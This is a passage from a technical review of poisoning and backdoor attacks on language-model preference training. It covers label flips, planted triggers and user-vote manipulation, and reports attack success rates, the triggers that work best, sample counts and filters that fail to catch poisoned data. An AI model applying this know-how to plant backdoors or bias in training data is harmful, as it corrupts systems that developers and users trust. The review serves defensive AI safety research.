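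Wang and colleagues also tested a simple defence that discards the 5% of training examples with the highest loss. It reduced the share of longer answers from 73% to 65% but raised the share of harmful answers from 9.9% to 12.0%. The defence probably discarded some examples that helped make the model safe.

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Junlin Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a much smaller attack, with a 100% success rate in one dataset after poisoning only 0.3% of the data. (Junlin Wu is not the Wenbin Wu who ran the random-flip experiment.) The attacker has the narrow goal of making the reward model score one chosen answer, already in the data, above or below other answers. The success rate is the share of other answers for which this works.

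The dataset was a 30,000-comparison version of PKU-SafeRLHF, so 0.3% is about 90 labels. In the hardest test, the attacker promoted the answer that a clean LLaMA-7B reward model had scored lowest. After the flips, that answer outscored all the answers in the comparison set, and the model's overall accuracy barely changed. Wu and colleagues ran the experiment only once because it was expensive.

They attribute the ease of the attack to repetition. The dataset covers a limited set of prompts and answers, many of them identical, so a few flips can reverse most of the evidence about one answer. The same methods did worse elsewhere, with a success rate of 60–70% on product reviews when 1% of labels were flipped, and only just over 50% on two of three simulated robot tasks when 10% were flipped.

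The effect carried through to a tuned language model. The model originally gave a randomly chosen target answer less than 1% of the time. Flipping 1% of the labels (about 300) raised that rate to 93%, and flipping 5% raised it to 99%. The paper gives no result for a tuned model with 0.3% of the labels flipped.

Three defences had little effect on the 0.3% attack. One removed unusual examples, another removed examples with high loss, and the third, ALIBI, added noise to the labels to make training differentially private. ALIBI's failure is unsurprising, because a privacy guarantee for one label becomes very weak when extended to a group of 90. Wu and colleagues recommend collecting labels from many people and taking a majority vote on each pair. Only 70 annotators produced the full PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, so four dishonest ones could have corrupted nearly 6% of it.

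Shi and colleagues published a more recent test, an attack on safety-related labels, in 2025 and revised it in 2026. They trained Llama-3.2-based reward models on about 102,000 comparisons and chose labels to flip in three ways: at random, by the size of the reward gap, and by their safety-feature scores. The table shows the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly.

| Model | How they chose the flips | Safety, clean | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, clean | Chat, 0.5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
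|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | At random | 92.3 | 93.2 | 92.8 | 89.4 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| 1B | By reward gap | 92.3 | 89.9 | 77.7 | 89.4 | 88.8 | 57.5 |
| 1B | By safety features | 92.3 | 83.1 | 71.8 | 89.4 | 89.1 | 91.3 |
| 3B | At random | 94.9 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 89.1 | 90.2 | 84.6 |
| 3B | By reward gap | 94.9 | 93.2 | 81.1 | 89.1 | 86.6 | 54.5 |
| 3B | By safety features | 94.9 | 86.9 | 75.1 | 89.1 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

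The 0.5% columns match the corrupted fraction for 800 flips in the reference setting. At that rate, random flips had no visible effect on safety, while about 510 flips chosen using safety features more than doubled the smaller model's error rate on safety, from 7.7% to 16.9%. Its chat score stayed within the range seen with random flips. The larger model lost slightly less safety accuracy, but comparing two small models can't show whether scale protects against this attack.

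These scores describe only the reward models, since Shi and colleagues did not use those models to tune a language model. None of the label-flipping studies here tuned a model with more than 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear how today's much larger models would respond to flipped labels.

### Why chosen flips do more damage

In a linear model, 800 flips have 800 times the effect of one if they all change the gradient in the same direction, but only about 28 times the effect if the changes are at right angles to each other. Random flips are close to the right-angle case because most of them change the gradient in unrelated directions. An attacker can choose pairs whose flips change it in more similar directions.

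Random flips also have a systematic effect, but they only weaken what the model learns from the correct labels, by about 1% when 800 of 160,000 labels are flipped. Deliberately chosen flips can make the model learn a different preference. In Wu's experiment, even heavy random corruption made the reward model less confident but did not make it confidently wrong more often.

An attacker can also concentrate the flipped labels on one topic. Suppose 1,000 of the 160,000 comparisons concern a single topic and the honest labels on it all agree. Flipping 800 labels at random across the dataset reverses about five of these, leaving the right answer with roughly 99.5% of the votes. If an attacker uses all 800 flips on the topic, the right answer is left with 20%. If the model fits these shares, the reward gap on the topic is about +5.3 after the random flips and −1.4 after the targeted ones.

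The attack would barely change average accuracy. Even if the model gets every comparison on the topic wrong, its overall accuracy falls by at most 0.6 points, less than the 0.9-point drop caused by 16,000 random flips in Wu's experiment. With 8,552 test pairs and an accuracy of about two thirds, the standard error is 0.5 points, so a developer could easily attribute the drop to chance.

Accuracy is also measured only on the answers in the test set. Tuning pushes the language model towards the highest-scoring answers, including ones unlike any that judges compared. That may be why harmful answers nearly doubled in Wang and colleagues' random-flip run while accuracy held steady. Scoring each subject separately helps, as Shi and colleagues' safety score shows, but the developer has to think of the right subject in advance.

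Wu used a more sensitive statistical test, comparing five corrupted training runs with five clean ones, and could reliably detect even 10% random corruption. But a developer who suspects that their only dataset is corrupted has no clean runs for comparison.

### One user's votes

Many developers also learn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that users cast in their products. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied how far a single user could steer a model with these votes. The user writes the prompts and casts the votes, but the model writes the answers, so the attacker has more control than with a label flip and less than with an injected pair. In the simulated attack, the user gets the model to state a falsehood some of the time, upvotes it when it appears and downvotes the correct alternative.

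The main experiments tuned Zephyr-7B-beta on 200 of the attacker's examples mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. They used KTO, a training method which uses individual approved and rejected answers instead of pairs. Before the attack, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker had phrased the prompts. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

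Adding ordinary feedback did little to weaken the attack. A hundred planted examples were enough for a statistically significant effect, and when Hillel and colleagues mixed them with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. They suggest that feedback on unrelated subjects doesn't counteract the false claim. The linear trigger example behaved the same way when trained in a single pass with a constant step size. But the planted examples still made up about 1% of the data, and the experiment did not test 100 examples among 160,000.

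The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With as many as 2,000 planted examples in a dataset of 5,000, it still gave its original answers to open questions about the animal and the news. With 5,000 planted examples in a dataset of 10,000, it repeated the falsehood in 16% of its answers. The exception was insecure code, where the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its programs after only 200 planted examples. It could already write the code both ways, so the votes only had to change which version it favored.

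Switching from KTO to DPO also weakened the attack. With the same 200 planted examples, the reported rates were 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open ones. The 11% is far below the 51% to 65% that Hillel and colleagues found with KTO, although they call the effects of the two methods comparable.

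## Experiments that plant backdoors through preference data

In the linear trigger example, 800 injected pairs were enough to plant a backdoor because no honest comparison contained the trigger. Real networks have to learn the trigger feature, and in RLHF the backdoor must also pass from the reward model to the language model.

A reward model has a backdoor if it ranks answers normally on ordinary prompts but favors the kind of answer the attacker wants when the prompt contains the trigger. Users never see the reward model's scores, so the backdoor does harm only if the language model learns to give those answers. In theory the language model should always learn them, because the ideal tuned policy magnifies any change in reward by 1/τ, but in practice reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the language model produces.

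### The reward model gives way before the policy

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested both steps. Their attacker is an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. They altered a random share of the 42,537 harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF in this way and trained reward models based on LLaMA-2. The attack changes the prompt as well as the label, so a theorem about label flips alone doesn't cover it.

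The table shows how often the reward models scored the harmless answer higher, on about 2,200 test pairs.

| Poisoned share | Comparisons | 7B model, no trigger | 7B model, trigger | 13B model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
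| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

The clean 7B model is right about 73% of the time, so completely reversing its rankings would lower its accuracy to about 27%. Poisoning 0.5% of the data moved accuracy with the trigger two thirds of the way to that level, and poisoning 5% moved it almost all the way. Accuracy without the trigger did not fall, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

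Rando and Tramèr then tuned language models against the 7B reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this stage. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. They then used a clean reward model to evaluate the tuned models' answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger. For both model sizes, after one pass over the training prompts, the backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the comparisons were poisoned.

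They suggest that RLHF tolerates a few planted labels because it already has to tolerate a lot of disagreement between annotators. The table points to another reason: at a 0.5% poisoning rate, the reward model favors the harmful answer in only 57% of triggered pairs, so PPO gets a weak and inconsistent reward signal. The number of triggered prompts matters too. If the untuned model gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful prompts and writes one answer per prompt, a pass over 212 triggered prompts produces about two harmful answers to reward, compared with about 21 for a pass over 2,127.

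If so, longer training should weaken the protection, and it did. With a second pass of PPO, poisoning 3% of the data was enough to implant the backdoor, although it was weaker than the backdoor from one pass at 5%. An attack limited to prompts about murder also worked at 3%, but it had little effect on other harmful topics.

The exact threshold may not be reliable. Rando and Tramèr describe their training pipeline as brittle, and some of the answers they print repeat the same short refusal for quite different prompts. They also assume that the developer reuses the reward model's training prompts, including those with the trigger, for PPO.

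### How the second stage can amplify an attack

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) found cases in which the second stage helped the attacker. They injected preference pairs that favored answers with a positive or negative mention of a chosen company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees. The attack has no trigger, so it isn't strictly a backdoor, but it too has to pass from the reward model to the policy.

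The researchers added 3,500 preference pairs to SHP (1% of its size) or 2,000 to the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (4.6%). Both models came from the FLAN-T5 family, with 3 billion parameters for the reward model and 11 billion for the language model. Instead of PPO, the researchers trained the language model with best-of-N selection. The language model generated 32 answers to each prompt and was then trained on the answer the reward model scored highest. They repeated this process three times.

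An attack counted as successful if the wanted mentions kept increasing and ended up in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. Attacks succeeded for 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment. In ten of these, all positive, the wanted mention appeared in at least 95% of the top-ranked answers. Negative mentions were harder to plant, and in five negative cases the rate stayed at or below 3%.

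Selection can amplify a planted answer strongly because the answer needs to appear in only one of the samples. Suppose the reward model always ranks the planted answer first and the language model produces it 1% of the time. At least one of 32 samples will then contain it in 27% of cases, so one round can raise its rate to about 27%. From a starting rate of 0.01%, one round reaches only 0.3%.

The experiments showed a similar dependence on the starting point. Every attack succeeded when the language model produced the mention the attacker wanted more than 5.3% of the time before the first round. The reward model also had to strongly prefer planted answers, since a planted answer must beat 31 others. With one exception, attacks failed if the reward model preferred planted answers to the original best ones in fewer than 82.8% of test pairs.

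The starting rates were high partly because the attacker's texts were also in the supervised fine-tuning data, making up 5.1% of the SHP examples and 2.3% of the HH-RLHF examples. Baumgärtner and colleagues expect that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would succeed mainly with things the language model already mentions often.

The second stage therefore does not reliably block backdoors. It holds back a behaviour that the language model rarely produces if training is short, but it makes a behaviour that is already fairly common more frequent. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data can also plant a trigger that bypasses safety training when a program, rather than a learned reward model, checks the answers.

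### Is DPO easier to attack than PPO?

One might expect DPO to be easier to attack than PPO, because it trains directly on the attacker's comparisons and the language model doesn't have to produce the planted answer first. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, report that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough for DPO, whereas PPO needs at least 4%.

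These two figures come from different kinds of attack. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained three models of about 7 billion parameters on the same 42,537 comparisons as Rando and Tramèr, with τ = 0.1. In one attack, they poisoned random comparisons. In the other, they poisoned comparisons with large implicit reward gaps, which they chose using a model trained on the clean data. The table shows how much more harmful the answers became when the prompt contained the trigger, measured by a clean reward model on 200 prompts.

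| Model | Passes over the data | 0.5%, random | 0.5%, chosen | 4%, random | 4%, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | −0.20 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 5.42 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 0.08 | 2.46 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1.63 | 5.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 0.14 | 1.62 | 3.01 | 6.22 |
| Gemma 7B | 2 | 0.23 | 2.65 | 4.72 | 6.01 |
| Gemma 7B | 5 | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.25 | 5.98 |

Poisoning a random 0.5% of the comparisons had almost no effect. Poisoning a chosen 0.5% did have an effect, but on Llama and Mistral most of it took more than two training passes to develop. After five passes, the effect was between about half and four fifths of that of random poisoning at 4%. The chosen 0.5% looks stronger in GPT-4's harmfulness ratings of Llama's answers, which averaged 3.42 out of 5 after five passes, compared with 3.43 for random poisoning at 4%.

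DPO and PPO hardly differ under random poisoning. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, a longer version of the paper, puts the threshold at around 4% to 5% for both. It also compares two passes of DPO with one pass of reward training and one of PPO at 10% random poisoning, and finds similar results. These findings don't support the prediction from Nika and colleagues' theory that DPO would resist distant targets better than RLHF.

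The studies still differ in how much an attacker gains by choosing carefully which comparisons to poison. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the most harmful conversations, the effect on their reward models was about the same as with random poisoning. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two levels of learning weaken an efficient attack. They may be right, but neither study tested the same selection with both PPO and DPO for the same number of training passes.

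A single annotator would probably also lack the knowledge needed to choose the best comparisons to corrupt. The best comparisons for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top choices at the 0.5% level, so an attacker could sometimes use one model to plan an attack on another.

Wu found that in attacks without a trigger, flipping the pairs with the largest reward gaps did the least damage, contrary to what a linear model suggests. By contrast, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that flipping pairs with large gaps did more damage than flipping random ones, both with and without a trigger. Attacks without a trigger were still much harder. They required flipping 25% of the labels, chosen by reward gap, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random.

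### Learning the preference without giving the answer

Skipping the sampling step has a drawback for the attacker too, because DPO only changes the relative odds of two particular answers. The model can meet the DPO objective without ever producing either one.

Suppose the planted answer has a log-probability of −105 and the rejected answer −100. Training can reverse their order by lowering the rejected answer to −110 without changing the planted one. The planted answer is then about 150 times as likely as the rejected answer, but the model will still almost never write it.

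In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Yixin Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured both the preference and the behaviour. They ran one pass of DPO on HH-RLHF with 10% of the pairs poisoned. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer took a negative stance on AI and the rejected one did not. Any prompt about AI acted as the trigger.

| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs ranked as the attacker wanted, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
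| The same, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| New prompts about AI answered negatively, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

Both models learned nearly all of the planted preferences, but Qwen's responses rarely reflected them. Learning was measured on the training pairs and responses on new prompts, so some of the shortfall could be memorization that didn't generalize. Ranking held-out poisoned pairs would test this, but Yixin Wu and colleagues don't report doing so.

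How much the two answers in a pair differ also matters. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) planted opinions in Llama-2-7b-chat and found DPO ineffective at making the model more positive about a topic. The paper attributes this to the model's answers already being fairly positive, which left little difference between the preferred and rejected texts. Baumgärtner and colleagues had found positive mentions easier to plant than negative ones, but they were trying to get the model to name something it would normally leave out, so even a positive planted answer differed clearly from the original.

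### Large differences between models

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 models with DPO on HH-RLHF. They poisoned 3% of the dataset (about 4,800 comparisons) so that a trigger would make the model mention a chosen subject. The table shows how much the share of answers mentioning the subject rose, in percentage points, for eight of the models.

| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration | Average |
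|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5b | 3.4 | 2.5 | 8.6 | 17.4 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7b | 3.8 | 1.7 | 77.7 | 40.9 | 31.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14b | 77.4 | 83.7 | 72.1 | 79.9 | 78.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-32b | 66.5 | 76.8 | 54.4 | 18.5 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2-7b | 4.3 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 72.4 | 66.9 |
| Llama-2-13b | 11.1 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Qwen-1.5-14b | 64.8 | 82.9 | 97.5 | 82.3 | 81.9 |
| Yi-1.5-9b | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

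Model size does not explain the pattern. Larger Qwen-2.5 models were mostly easier to attack, while the larger Llama-2 model was much harder. The attack made Llama-2-7b mention Trump in nearly every triggered answer but had almost no effect when the target was Tesla. Testing a single model with a single target could therefore lead to the conclusion that DPO is very vulnerable or nearly immune. The largest of these models has 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading systems.

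The choice of trigger made as much difference as the choice of model. With Llama-3-8b as the model and Tesla as the subject, eight triggers produced success rates from 5% to 97%. Strings that looked out of place in the prompt tended to work best. A common polite word that appears in many honest prompts was among the worst, at 6.7% for this model and 3.4% for Qwen-1.5-14b. This fits the linear theory, in which honest comparisons protect the features they cover.

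Triggers can also work without appearing in the data. Fu and colleagues put a year in every training prompt and poisoned only those marked 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 for the years 2020 to 2023 and 27 for 2024 and 2025. For 2026 and 2027, which did not appear in training, the scores were 28 and 32. Searching the dataset for suspicious strings would therefore miss some prompts that set off the backdoor.

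Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% for three models and two subjects. They found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly linearly with the share, and concluded that even a minimal amount of poison can have a substantial effect. But their fitted formulas suggest that small shares have little effect. At 0.5%, the mention rate is only 1.3 to 2.5 times its starting value and does not exceed 2% of answers in any of the six cases. At ten comparisons in 160,000, it rises by about 1% of its starting value.

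The fits are rough, though. For Qwen-1.5-14b and Tesla, the formula gives 6.5% at a 3% share, compared with 65% in the main experiment. The fits also cover only one trigger, which is not among the strongest.

### The number of planted records or their share

All these studies express the attack as a percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this is the wrong unit. Their study, by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, covered pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not preference labels.

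Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed in documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred of these documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

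In the linear reward model, one would expect a constant number if nλ stays fixed as the dataset grows, and a constant share if λ stays fixed.

The fine-tuning experiment closely fits the first case. It increased the clean data by adding harmless instructions, while the number of examples directly relevant to the attack, which paired harmful requests without the trigger with refusals, always equalled the number of poisoned examples. Extra data unrelated to the trigger should not be expected to dilute the trigger's effect.

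Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user named Michael asks for a bird and the answer is an outdated name. The model then adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to unrelated questions from Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users got current names, the rate rose to 71.9% for Michael and stayed low for other users.

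They explain this with penalized regression. Suppose a feature of the task (naming birds) has size s, the trigger feature has size 1, and both appear in every poisoned example. Many combinations of weights a and b satisfy sa + b = 1. The penalty selects the smallest, which gives the trigger a weight of

b = 1/(s² + 1).

With s = 3, the trigger gets a weight of 0.1, so it has little effect by itself on a different task. Clean examples that contain the task without the trigger force a towards zero, so b has to rise towards 1. The linear trigger example could not show this effect because its injected pairs differed only in the trigger feature.

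The backdoor still depended on having enough poisoned examples. With 100 poisoned examples instead of 600 and the same total amount of data, another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, showed the persona in only 7.7% of its answers. These experiments also used supervised fine-tuning. In preference data, the equivalent clean examples would be honest comparisons of similar answers without the trigger, and HH-RLHF contains many such comparisons.

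It is still unclear whether the success of an attack on preference data depends on the number of poisoned labels or on their share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of attacks after pretraining, including Rando and Tramèr's and PoisonBench, did not examine how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. PoisonBench varied the poisoned share but kept the dataset's size fixed, so the number and the share rose together. None of the later preference experiments described here separates them either.

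The indirect evidence is mixed on whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters more. In Rando and Tramèr's two-pass run at 3%, PPO used triggered prompts about 2,550 times, compared with 2,127 times in a single pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. They take this as a sign that the share matters more, but the second pass repeated the same prompts, which may teach the model less than new ones would. Baumgärtner and colleagues succeeded with a similar number of injected pairs in two datasets whose poisoned shares differed by a factor of 4.6, which suggests that the number matters more. However, those datasets also differed in content and in how much poisoned data was used in supervised fine-tuning.

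For a dataset of 160,000 comparisons, the two readings give the following thresholds for Rando and Tramèr's attack.

| | If the number matters | If the share matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model mostly reversed by the trigger | 212 | 800 |
| Backdoor in the policy after one pass of PPO | 2,127 | 8,000 |

Under either reading, 800 corrupted comparisons would be enough to compromise the reward model but not the policy. An attacker who knew the model and could choose the comparisons might do noticeable damage through DPO with the same number, given enough passes over the data. None of the preference experiments produced a working backdoor with anywhere near as few as ten corrupted comparisons.

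### What defences have been able to stop

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several filters for removing planted data. Filters based on outliers in the network's internal representations, unusual clusters of gradients, and high loss all missed most of the poisoned examples. Discarding the examples with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned comparisons when they were chosen for their large reward gaps, but did not work when they were chosen at random.

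Changing the training loss helped only a little. Fu and colleagues compared five versions of preference training on Llama-2-7b, using an attack that lowered the quality of answers to prompts containing the trigger. Quality fell by an average of 30.0 points with DPO and 28.6 with robust DPO, which corrects only for random label flips. The smallest drop was 22.7 points, with identity preference optimization (IPO), which is designed to reduce overfitting.

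Keeping the training stages separate looks more promising, as does voting among separately trained models, which Ghitu and Wicker tested. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among a poisoned language model's answers, it picked few of the planted answers until they were the majority. They recommend using different data sources for supervised fine-tuning and the reward model. Rando and Tramèr's attack suggests that running PPO only on prompts from a trusted source could also help, though they did not test this. The trigger would then never appear during the policy's training, but the reward model would keep its backdoor and would be unsafe for ranking answers in a finished product.

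Clarke and colleagues' result also undermines the precaution of training a test model on a supplier's data and looking for bad behaviour. In one of their experiments, a model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples never showed the planted behaviour, which was answering in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it gave German answers to 72% of prompts containing the trigger. A developer who tested the supplier's data separately would have approved it.
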